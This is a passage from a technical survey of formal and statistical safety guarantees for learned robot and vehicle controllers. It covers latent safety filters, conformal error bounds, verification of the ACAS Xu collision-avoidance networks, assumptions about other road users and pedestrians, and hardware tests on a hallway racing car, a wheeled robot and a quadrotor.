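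The learned value function is also hard to reuse as a barrier function. A barrier condition depends on how fast the function changes, but the classifier's training mainly determines the function's sign. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, identify this mismatch and also find that the value estimates are inaccurate for the ordinary controller's actions, which the filter has to evaluate. If the unsafe set changes, the value function normally has to be retrained. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by making the unsafe set an input, which a user can specify with an image.

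### When the world model predicts wrongly

The filter for the bag of sweets was trained only on red Skittles bags. It still prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, but failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar objects, but the dynamics model had not been trained on how they move.

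A world model can fail to predict danger in situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car in an environment with two forbidden regions, one of which the car never entered. When they simulated a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions will rate the drive as safe.

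UNISafe addresses this problem by training several networks to predict the next latent state and measuring how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure and steers away from it. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of attempts that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%.

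Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on familiar data because they have no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation. Several networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) produced this failure with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' outputs continued to agree until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the prediction error directly. After each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one encoded from the new image. It sets a radius based on recent differences, then takes the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction. In the slippery zone, the radius grew, the lowest value fell, and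 the car turned away in time.

They also tested the filter on a robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the filter corrected twice as many throws that would otherwise have missed as the best earlier filter did.

The accompanying theorem is much weaker than these results. At the settings used on the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that errors exceed the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the time steps in a run of T steps. In a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that allows errors to exceed the radius in up to 56% of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which the filter's interventions can violate. Cao and Bansal say the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantees.

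### A planner with calibrated latent errors

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath and colleagues come closer to a certificate by combining a latent model with an explicit error set and computed reachable sets. The encoder compresses each image into a list z of 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. A single image does not show motion, so the state s contains both z and the change in z since the previous image. A network with two hidden layers predicts the next s from the current s and the action, and training compares its predictions with the encoded images over five steps. Another loss term pushes the latent states to spread out in roughly a normal distribution, because the encoder could otherwise make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point.

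The error e is the difference between the encoded next state and the prediction. The error set is an ellipsoid:

eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q.

One half of the calibration data determines its shape Σ, and conformal prediction on the other half determines its size q. Σ is the same everywhere for the rope and cube tasks, but for the arm task a network computes it from the state and action.

Nath and colleagues define the unsafe set with a small classifier c, trained on simulated images that the simulator's rules label as safe or unsafe. A positive score means safe. To calibrate the classifier, they run it on held-out unsafe images and set a threshold η high enough that only a chosen fraction score above it. The planner treats a latent state z as safe only if c(z) ≥ η.

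The planner optimises a sequence of actions together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. It computes a *tube*, a set of possible latent states around each planned one, and adds a margin τ to the safety constraint:

c(planned state) ≥ η + τ.

Suppose the latent state is a single number, the error is at most 0.1 per step, and feedback halves each deviation by the next step. After three steps, the deviation is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.175. If the classifier's score changes by 3 per unit of latent state, τ is 0.525. With η = 0.2, the planned state must score at least 0.725.

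### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of Nath and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all latent states and actions stay in their tubes for the T steps of a plan. It has three main assumptions:

- Exchangeability: at each step, the error score in operation is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- Containment: the error set at the state the robot actually reaches fits inside the one the planner used.
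- Robust correctness: the feedback rule keeps deviations inside the tubes for every allowed error, when those deviations follow a linear approximation of the model.

The source of the calibration data makes exchangeability doubtful. The data are described as held out in the main text, but according to the appendix they came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If a model was fitted to those same transitions, its errors on them will tend to be smaller than on new ones. The planner's actions may also differ from the expert's.

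Containment holds automatically for the rope and cube because their error sets have a fixed shape and size. For the arm, the planner uses the ellipsoid at the planned state, but the ellipsoid at the real state could be larger.

The linear approximation leaves a gap in the proof. Suppose the model predicts s² as the next state and the plan passes through s = 1. If the real state is 1.2, the model's prediction is 0.44 above the planned next state, but the linear approximation gives 0.40. The calibrated error does not include this 0.04 difference, because it measures only the difference between the real next state and the full model's prediction. A complete proof would have to bound the linear approximation's error and add it to the error set.

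The guaranteed probabilities of success are also modest. Nath and colleagues set the allowed failure rate to 10% for the arm and cube and 40% for the rope. If the rope figure applies to a whole plan of ten steps, the theorem guarantees at least a 60% chance of success over half a second, at the sampling rate of the recorded data. As with Srinivasan and colleagues' planner, replanning weakens the guarantee further. Here the bound on the failure probability reaches 100% after 25 steps, while the recorded rope episodes last about 80 steps.

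### Safety rates in three simulated tasks

Nath and colleagues tested 35 start-goal pairs in each of three simulated tasks. A two-joint arm had to keep its second joint out of a forbidden range of angles. A robot moving a cube had to keep its gripper below 9 cm. In the only task with an obstacle, two arms had to move a rope over a bump on a table. The table shows how often each method satisfied the constraints.

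| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
| Same constraints without tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because its planner used the same model and classifier as the full planner. Using tubes to allow for model error raised the safety rate from 31% to 94% on the cube and from 69% to 100% on the rope, but lowered the share of rope trials that reached the goal from 92% to 89%.

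The latent filter's results may be weaker evidence about the method in general. Nath and colleagues trained their own version of the filter, and on the rope task it was less safe than using no constraints. They attribute its rope collisions to a value function that failed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Nakamura and colleagues' filter reduced failures in each of their main tests, although on different tasks.

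The full planner took 0.65 seconds per step on the rope task, 13 times the interval between recorded images. A simulation can be paused during planning, unlike a moving vehicle. In the reported hardware trials, two real arms moved and stretched a rope using the ordinary planner, without tubes or safety constraints. These trials show that the latent model can guide real arms towards a goal image, but they did not test the safety method.

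### Perception-error bounds and models of the camera

An engineer can keep the state in physical units by training a perception network to estimate it from images and bounding the network's error. Suppose a car's camera system estimates distance to within 0.5 m and speed to within 0.2 m/s, and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². At an estimated 10 m/s, the true speed may be 10.2 m/s, which requires 10.2²/8 = 13.0 m to stop. The estimated distance must therefore exceed 13.5 m, compared with 12.5 m if both estimates were exact. In 2021, Dean, Taylor and colleagues used the same principle in "measurement-robust" barrier functions, which add a margin for perception error.

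A great advantage is that the unsafe set is still defined by a distance in metres, so the proof is about physical collisions. The difficult part of the description premise now depends on the bound on perception error, which needs the same kind of support as a bound on model error. A bound measured in clear weather may fail in fog. Nath and colleagues object that the training images must be paired with true states, which are often impractical to collect. For a rope, it is unclear which short list of numbers would describe the state.

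Another approach includes a model of the camera in the proof. A generative network G produces an image from the true state x and a few numbers w, which represent variations such as lighting. The controller π takes this image as input, so its action π(G(x, w)) depends only on the few numbers in x and w. Reachability tools can then bound the action over a set of states and a set W of variations, without considering every possible combination of pixels.

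The proof covers the images that G can generate. It applies to a real camera only if every image taken from state x matches G(x, w) for some w in W, or differs from it by an amount the proof covers. If no training image shows a low sun, for example, G may never produce the glare that makes the controller miss an obstacle. Comparing a finite set of real images with generated ones can reveal such gaps but cannot rule them out.

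### From latent states to physical collisions

If the theorem's assumptions hold and each tube lies inside the learned safe set, the robot's latent states stay where the classifier's score is above its threshold. This guarantees physical safety only if no real collision has a latent state in that region, which Nath and colleagues do not prove. They calibrate the threshold to limit how often the classifier labels unsafe images as safe, assuming those images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. That assumption can fail because the planner, in searching for efficient plans, can favour states that the classifier wrongly labels safe.

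The labels can also be wrong. In the rope task, the simulator labels whether the rope touches the bump using a rule based on an estimate of how far the rope sags. Calibration measures how well the classifier reproduces those labels, so it cannot detect a contact that the rule misses.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for extending a safety proof from the latent model to the real system. First, the encoder must map no unsafe state into the latent safe set. Second, the engineer needs a bound, valid for all relevant states, on the difference between the encoded real motion and the latent model's prediction. A latent barrier function with a margin proportional to that bound then keeps the real system safe. Both conditions refer to the true state, which a robot with only a camera does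 not measure.

Accurate latent predictions do not guarantee a useful bound on physical safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared 60 learned encoders for a cart on a track, and 59 of them kept the cart on the track. A useful bound was possible with 29 of the 30 encoders trained to preserve information about safety, but with none of the 29 ordinary encoders. The latent model's prediction error did not indicate which encoders allowed such a bound.

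In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter that used the ordinary encoder accepted the proposed action in both scenes of 116 pairs, although the ball hits the block in one scene of each pair. A proof about that encoder's latent states would treat the two scenes as practically the same.

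## Other vehicles and moving obstacles

Even a perfect model of a car's own motion and perfect sensors do not rule out a collision, because other road users move too. Suppose an automated car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, and is certain to clear the oncoming lane in exactly 4 seconds. An oncoming car is 60 m from the crossing point, travelling at 10 m/s. Whether an engineer can certify the turn depends on what they assume about the other driver:

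- Known path: the driver keeps a constant speed and covers 40 m in the 4 seconds. The turn is safe with 20 m to spare, but the certificate no longer applies if the driver speeds up.
- Bounded acceleration: the driver may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and could cover 64 m, so the engineer cannot certify the turn. With the oncoming car 65 m away they could, and the certificate would hold for anything the driver did within that limit.
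- Obedience to traffic rules: the driver may accelerate, but not beyond the speed limit of 50 km/h. The oncoming car then covers at most 53 m, and the engineer can certify the turn. The certificate excludes collisions only with drivers who obey the limit.
- Statistical prediction: suppose conformal prediction, applied to recordings of similar junctions, gives 50 m as a 95% bound on the distance covered. The engineer can then limit the probability of a collision to 5%, provided that this encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

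In each case the state includes the other car's position and speed, and the error set includes whatever its driver may do. The error premise is therefore partly a claim about that driver's behaviour. Wu and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proofs for moving obstacles by treating the obstacles' paths as known.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have studied these assumptions most thoroughly for aircraft. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions. ACAS Xa tells the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu tells uncrewed aircraft to turn. Both are designed to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically.

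The designers of ACAS Xu computed a large table that scores every possible advisory in every encounter. The scores combine a heavy penalty for near collisions with smaller ones for unnecessary alerts. The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in about 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are the scores for no alert ("clear of conflict"), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second.

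Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used neural networks to compress a table of climb and descent advisories from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. The networks chose the table's advisory 94.9% of the time, so the approximation changes some of the advice.

### One decision or a whole encounter

Most work on these networks verifies *input-output properties*. One, for example, requires a network to command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ten of these properties as a benchmark, with 186 checks. Some checks originally took days or never finished, but the 2026 tools had a limit of 116 seconds per check.

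An input-output property concerns a single decision. The networks could satisfy all ten properties and still allow a collision, because the turn may come too late or the next advisory may reverse it. A proof that excludes collisions must cover the motion of both aircraft throughout the encounter.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, checked whether VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on an early version of ACAS X, avoids collisions. They assumed the intruder flies level. They divided the possible encounters into 3.65 million cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the system's neural networks could give in each cell, which took 175 hours of processor time. Starting 40 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, they computed second by second which cells the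 aircraft could reach. After those 40 seconds, none of the reachable cells was within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude.

The proof also assumes that the pilot responds at once and, for most advisories, accelerates at between a quarter and a third of gravity. It failed when the pilot could accelerate at up to half of gravity, and also when the pilot could respond after a three-second delay. With the delay, a pilot told to descend might keep climbing for three seconds and end up just above the intruder. The system would then advise a climb, just as the pilot began to follow the earlier advice to descend. Repeating this cycle could keep the aircraft near the intruder's altitude until the two collide. Allowing the system to reverse its advice only once restored the proof.

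### Collisions with an intruder that flies straight

Clavière and colleagues did not prove the ACAS Xu networks safe from every starting state, even though they assumed the intruder's path was known. Their intruder appears 8,000 feet away at the same altitude and flies straight, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. In 12 days of computation, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only about 75% when the intruder approached from the left or right. The remaining cases are undecided, since the proofs may have failed only because the computed sets were too large.

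Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found actual collisions over a wider range of speeds and distances. They also assumed a straight-flying intruder, perfect sensors and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Their method rounds the networks' inputs, which leaves finitely many cases to check for each network, then works backwards from possible collisions one second at a time. At each step it keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would give the advisory that leads to the collision. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision. They then replay that path with the unrounded inputs.

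The search usually found a collision within a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. Random testing rarely finds such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one batch in 14 produced any collisions.

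Bak and Tran proved safety when the equipped aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the system with rounded inputs. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks.

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined the network verifier nnenum with Verse, a tool that computes reachable sets for several vehicles. They examined two encounters with an intruder that never manoeuvres, varying the equipped aircraft's starting position along a line. In the first encounter, none of the computed sets crossed the intruder's path over 96 seconds, so the researchers called the networks' decisions safe. In the second, both aircraft flew much faster, and about half of the sets crossed the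 intruder's path.

A crossing indicates only a possible collision, because two aircraft can pass through the same point at different times. The safe result is also weaker than a proof, because Verse uses simulations to estimate how far nearby trajectories can spread apart, and the estimate holds only with a certain probability.

### Proofs without a time limit

An input-output property can be enough to prove the closed loop safe if it is derived from the equations of motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a simple example. A car at distance p from a wall sets its velocity v directly, with negative values meaning towards the wall, and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. If each decision satisfies

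p + Tv > 0,

the car cannot reach the wall before the next decision, and therefore never reaches it. With T = 0.5 seconds and p = 10 m, it may approach at just under 20 m/s. A verifier then only has to check that the network satisfies the inequality for every positive p.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied this idea to VerticalCAS networks with 270 neurons. An earlier proof by other researchers had established which advisories are safe in which states. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two networks safe and found counterexamples for six. One of the six reversed an instruction to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. They excluded clear-of-conflict advisories, so the two safety proofs do not cover collisions that happen because the system gives no warning. When the intruder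 could climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

These refutations do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, because that proof covered different networks and different states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters forward from 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, whereas Teuber and colleagues checked every state from which a safe choice still exists. Some of Teuber and colleagues' counterexamples may start from states that the networks would never bring about.

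### Intruders that manoeuvre

Real intruders turn and climb. Julian and Kochenderfer also proved a system with turn advisories safe against an intruder that may turn at up to 1° per second. The equipped aircraft flew slightly faster than the intruder and could turn at 2° to 4° per second after a strong advisory. As they relaxed the limits on how the aircraft move, they found potentially unsafe encounters. No controller can guarantee safety against every intruder, because a pilot in a faster aircraft can deliberately force a collision.

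In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested a small neural network controller against an intruder that tries to cause a collision. The intruder had three quarters of the vertical acceleration of the aircraft using the controller. The researchers divided the states into 23.2 million cells, including 185,000 critical cells, where only the right action could avoid a collision. They verified 21,400 of the critical cells and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. But only 9.9% of a random sample of encounters entered a critical cell.

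A worst-case proof treats a rare sequence of manoeuvres the same as a common one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore assigns probabilities to the manoeuvres. In its model, the intruder accelerates up or down at an eighth of gravity or keeps its vertical speed each second, with equal probability. The equipped aircraft follows the previous advisory, to represent a short delay, and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

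They again divided the states into cells and worked backwards from the near collisions. For each cell, they assumed that the networks would give the worst advisory they could give there, and that each manoeuvre would lead to the worst cell it could reach. Suppose the possible manoeuvres have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they lead to have collision probabilities of at most 2%, 5% and 10%. The collision probability for the current cell is then at most 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.5%.

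Ten days of computation produced a guarantee that the collision probability is below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 4.73%. The bounds were close to simulation estimates, so much of the remaining risk comes from the assumed behaviour of the two aircraft rather than from loose bounds.

The guarantee depends on those assumed probabilities. The model draws the intruder's acceleration independently each second, so the intruder accelerates upwards for ten seconds in a row in only about one 40-second encounter in 2,800. A real pilot who has decided to climb may accelerate upwards for that long. If such manoeuvres are more common in real flight than in the model, the real collision probability could exceed 6.05%.

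### Legal movements in road traffic

A car cannot protect itself against every movement another vehicle could physically make. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver can swerve into the car within about a second, even if the car has stopped. Engineers can obtain a useful certificate of collision avoidance in traffic by assuming that other road users obey the rules.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. For every nearby road user, their program computes the set of all positions it could occupy at each future moment without breaking traffic rules. An ordinary planner, which may be learned, proposes a manoeuvre. Before the car starts it, the program checks that the manoeuvre avoids all these sets and that a *fail-safe trajectory*, such as stopping in a safe place, is available afterwards.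 If the check fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory the program has already verified. In the left-turn example, the car would wait before crossing the oncoming lane until the program could verify the complete turn.

In tests of the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This is strong evidence that the check works independently of the planner. It is weaker evidence about accident rates, partly because recorded road users cannot react to the automated car.

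The guarantee is only that the car does not cause an accident as long as others obey the rules. In the left-turn example, a driver speeding at 70 km/h covers 78 m in 4 seconds and can hit the turning car. The program could stop assuming that a visibly speeding driver will obey the limit, but it could not do this in time for a driver who starts to speed after the car has begun to turn.

Prebet and colleagues later proved safety without a time limit for a simpler case, a car on a single highway lane with one other car ahead or behind. The other driver may brake and accelerate freely within fixed limits, so safety requires large gaps. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the one ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and the automated car responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead can stop within 56 m, while the automated car travels 15 m before responding and another 112.5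 m while braking. The gap must be at least 71 m, or 2.4 seconds of driving at that speed.

When Prebet and colleagues checked two neural controllers against the conditions from their proof, they found many counterexamples. The training simulator did not match the written specification of the driving task, and problems remained after they tried to fix the mismatch. A controller can therefore learn to drive safely among simulated cars that behave differently from the cars assumed in the proof.

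### Prediction regions for pedestrians

Bounded movement is a reasonable assumption for pedestrians, but the set of positions they could reach grows quickly. Someone who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within a circle 12 m across after three seconds. In a crowd, these circles can block every route. Shen and colleagues list the resulting standstill, known as the *freezing robot problem*, among the failures that planners must avoid.

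Statistical prediction gives smaller regions. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use a trained predictor to estimate each pedestrian's position at several future moments. Conformal prediction uses the predictor's errors on recorded walks to calculate a radius for each moment, and the planner stays outside circles of that radius around the predicted positions. If the radius is 1.2 m for predictions three seconds ahead, the circle is 2.4 m across instead of 12 m. They demonstrated the method in the CARLA driving simulator, at an intersection full of pedestrians.

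The main objection is that people react to the robot. Someone may step aside in the same direction as the robot, or a child may run up to it. If the recorded pedestrians walked without a robot nearby, or near one that moved differently, their paths are not exchangeable with those of pedestrians the robot now meets. Lindemann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot's actions do not change how pedestrians move. This assumption is plausible for a car far from pedestrians but not for a delivery robot on a crowded pavement.

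Calibration can be done with the robot present, but a new prediction region changes the robot's route, which changes people's reactions again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' repeated recalibration could in principle account for this, but it requires a limit on how much the errors change when the controller changes. Physics may provide such a limit for a machine, but there is no comparable source for people.

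Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, simulate how people would react to the robot's planned route, recalibrate the prediction regions on those simulated walks, and plan again. This addresses the circular dependence between the robot's plan and people's movements, but the calibration is only as accurate as the simulated reactions.

Planners can also model the reaction directly. Shen and colleagues describe *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, a method that assumes the robot and the person will each move partly out of the other's way. If they need to move 1 m apart and each is expected to move half that distance, a person who is looking at a phone and doesn't move leaves them 50 cm short. Later methods estimate how much each person is cooperating, but that estimate can also be wrong.

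A weaker guarantee, that the robot will stop before any contact, does not depend on how people react. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in half a second and travels 25 cm. A pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s covers at most 1 m in that time. If the robot starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.25 m, it will have stopped before any contact as long as the person stays within that speed limit, although the person may still walk into it.

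## Tests on physical robots and vehicles

Running a verified controller on a real machine tests all the assumptions behind its certificate at once. A collision within the time the certificate covers shows that at least one assumption was false, but a safe run does not show that all of them were true. The main hardware studies use only fixed obstacles or fixed limits on position and tilt, so other road users could not have caused the failures.

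### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Case Study*. Their car, a tenth the size of a real racing car, drove at up to 2.4 m/s along a hallway with a right-angled turn. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A neural network turned these distances directly into a steering angle ten times a second.

The proof used two models. The first predicted the car's position, speed and heading, using constants fitted to the real car. The second calculated what each laser beam would measure from a given position. A beam at an angle θ from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away travels d/cos θ, a distance that is hard to bound tightly at large angles. With the wall 1 m away, turning the beam from 0° to 1° changes the distance by less than a millimetre, but turning it from 75° to 76° changes it by 27 cm.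 Near the corner, a beam may hit either of two walls, and the program must follow both possibilities.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a tool that rewrites the network as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with switches between modes. This works for the tanh activation because y = tanh(tz) satisfies dy/dt = z(1 − y²). A program can therefore compute a neuron's output by solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1, and the same Taylor-model software can handle the network, the car and the laser beams.

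The researchers used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, to train 12 controllers that each took in 21 lidar beams, compared with 1,081 in a full scan. They wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a range 20 cm wide would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the turn. The verification tool Verisig proved this for seven of the 12 controllers. It divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or 0.2 cm if that failed, and needed roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time per controller. With 41 beams, it verified one controller for 98 of 100 pieces, and with 61 beams it never finished.

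Ivanov and colleagues then tested each controller in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They did ten runs per controller with the reflective surfaces uncovered and ten with most of them covered. The table shows how many runs ended without the car hitting a wall.

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Five verified with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
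| Two verified only with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the controllers without a proof in 90%. These results suggest that the model resembled the covered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour, but the two rates give no sign that the verified controllers were safer than the others. Six of the 70 verified runs ended in a crash, although the certificate rules out all crashes.

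With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs and the others in 58%. Safety was more closely related to how easily Verisig found a proof than to whether it found one. The five controllers that passed with the wider pieces were nearly always safe, while the two that needed narrower pieces nearly always crashed. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that controllers that need narrower pieces may be sensitive to small changes in the input. The training algorithm could also explain the difference, since all five controllers in the first group were trained with TD3 and both in the second with DDPG. The one TD3 controller without a proof was safe in nine of its ten runs with the surfaces uncovered.

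The crashes came from faulty distance readings. When a surface reflects a laser beam away, the sensor registers no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five beams near the turn. Two DDPG controllers were then safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. In the uncovered hallway, the same four controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 runs, respectively. The team could not train a controller that withstood these faults.

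Later work added the sensor errors to the model. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to each of the 21 simulated distances. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses the scans recorded in the real hallway to train a classifier that predicts which beams will fail at each position. The model sets those beams to the maximum range. Waite and colleagues also added a component that removes such faults before the controller reads the scan, and verified that the car then drives safely under the modelled faults. This addresses the cause of the 2020 crashes only to the extent that the classifier predicts the faults correctly. They evaluate the classifier by comparing the steering commands for real and modelled scans, but leave bounding the difference to future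 work.

### Five hundred runs with a wheeled robot

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a larger hardware test in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. In simulation, they trained a small network to drive a wheeled robot from laser distance readings across a 10 m square arena with eight cylinders. After training, they checked each state the robot had visited. A Taylor-model tool called POLAR bounded the speeds and turning rates the network could command if each input were off by up to 0.01. A program then took nine commands from within those bounds and simulated each until the next command was due. The *safety rate* is the share of states in which none of the nine commands brought the robot within 40 cm of an obstacle.

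He and colleagues then ran the controller 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a different robot from the simulated one, in a laboratory with a matching layout. The collision rate was 8.0%, or about 40 runs, compared with 1.7% in simulation. The safety rate was 99.2% on the real robot and 99.1% in simulation.

He and colleagues interpret the steady safety rate as evidence that the controller keeps its safety margins in the real world, but the collisions make this hard to accept. The check extends only one command ahead, so, like the one-second braking certificate, it can pass a state from which a crash is already unavoidable. He and colleagues acknowledge that the check is a sampled test, not a proof of closed-loop safety, so the collisions do not contradict a theorem.

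The check did provide some information about collisions. On the real robot, 0.1% of states failed it in successful runs, compared with 9% in runs that ended in a collision. This difference doesn't show in the overall rate because most of the states come from successful runs. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since a robot about to hit a cylinder is already close to it.

### Statistical model checking before deployment

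*Statistical model checking* simulates a controller in randomly drawn scenarios until the results support a limit on its failure probability. It needs a simulator but no equations that a reachability tool can analyse. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine it with training:

1. Compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which a linear controller is provably safe, according to a linear approximation of the machine.
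2. Train a neural controller on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state in the ellipsoid and a sequence of disturbances.
3. Test the controller on new random scenarios. If it breaks a safety limit or performs much worse than in training, add the failed scenarios to the training set and train again.
4. If no scenario fails, lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and repeat. If training cannot produce a controller that passes, go back to the last one that did and try another axis.

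A controller that passes has a failure probability of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. If no failures are allowed, passing takes at least 459 successful runs in a row. The 1% limit applies to runs of a fixed length, in the same simulator and with scenarios drawn in the same way.

The method enlarged the original ellipsoid 6.14 times for a cart that balances a pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. If these figures compare volumes, the average axis grew by about 57% in both cases, because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor twelve. The original ellipsoid has a proof that ignores nonlinear effects and disturbances, while the enlarged one has a statistical limit from a nonlinear simulator.

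Curcio and colleagues tested three controllers on real machines: the linear controller, a neural controller, and a neural controller trained with random noise in its inputs and outputs. On the cart, all three held the pole close to upright for 20 seconds from three starting positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing. The controller trained with noise settled within two seconds every time, while the linear one usually took almost the whole run.

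The quadrotor flew between target points in a cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 m. With the fan on, the linear controller failed, but both neural controllers completed the course. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to model mismatch combined with the wind. They do not say how many times they repeated each flight, so the failure rate is unknown.

The linear controller's certificate does not account for wind, so its assumption about error was false once the fan was on. A mathematical proof could include the fan's force in its error set, although the certified region would probably shrink, so this is not a general weakness of proofs compared with statistical checks. The statistical guarantee does not cover the fan either, because the simulated disturbances were small random noise. The neural controllers still succeeded, so they were more robust than the statistical check had established.

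Some controllers passed the statistical check and still failed in later tests. Curcio and colleagues tested controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the check for the small original ellipsoid. On the cart, the controller trained without noise could not stabilise the pole. For the quadrotor, neither first-stage controller could complete the course in a more detailed simulator configured to resemble the real drone. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving from simulation to reality. Another possible reason for the quadrotor failures is that the description premise did not hold, because the course took the drone outside the small ellipsoid, where the check did not apply.

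### Very small networks

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each, which need 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory. On a microcontroller, the slowest network took 0.26 ms to compute an action, less than 3% of the time between commands. Cao and colleagues train networks at this size from the start because shrinking a larger network after verification changes its outputs and invalidates the guarantee.

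They compared a plain design, in which the network alone controls the machine, with a *residual* design, in which the network adds a correction to the certified linear controller. In simulation, the residual design looked better for the quadrotor. It passed the check in all ten combinations of network size and control frequency, while the plain design passed in seven, and its verified regions were larger on average.

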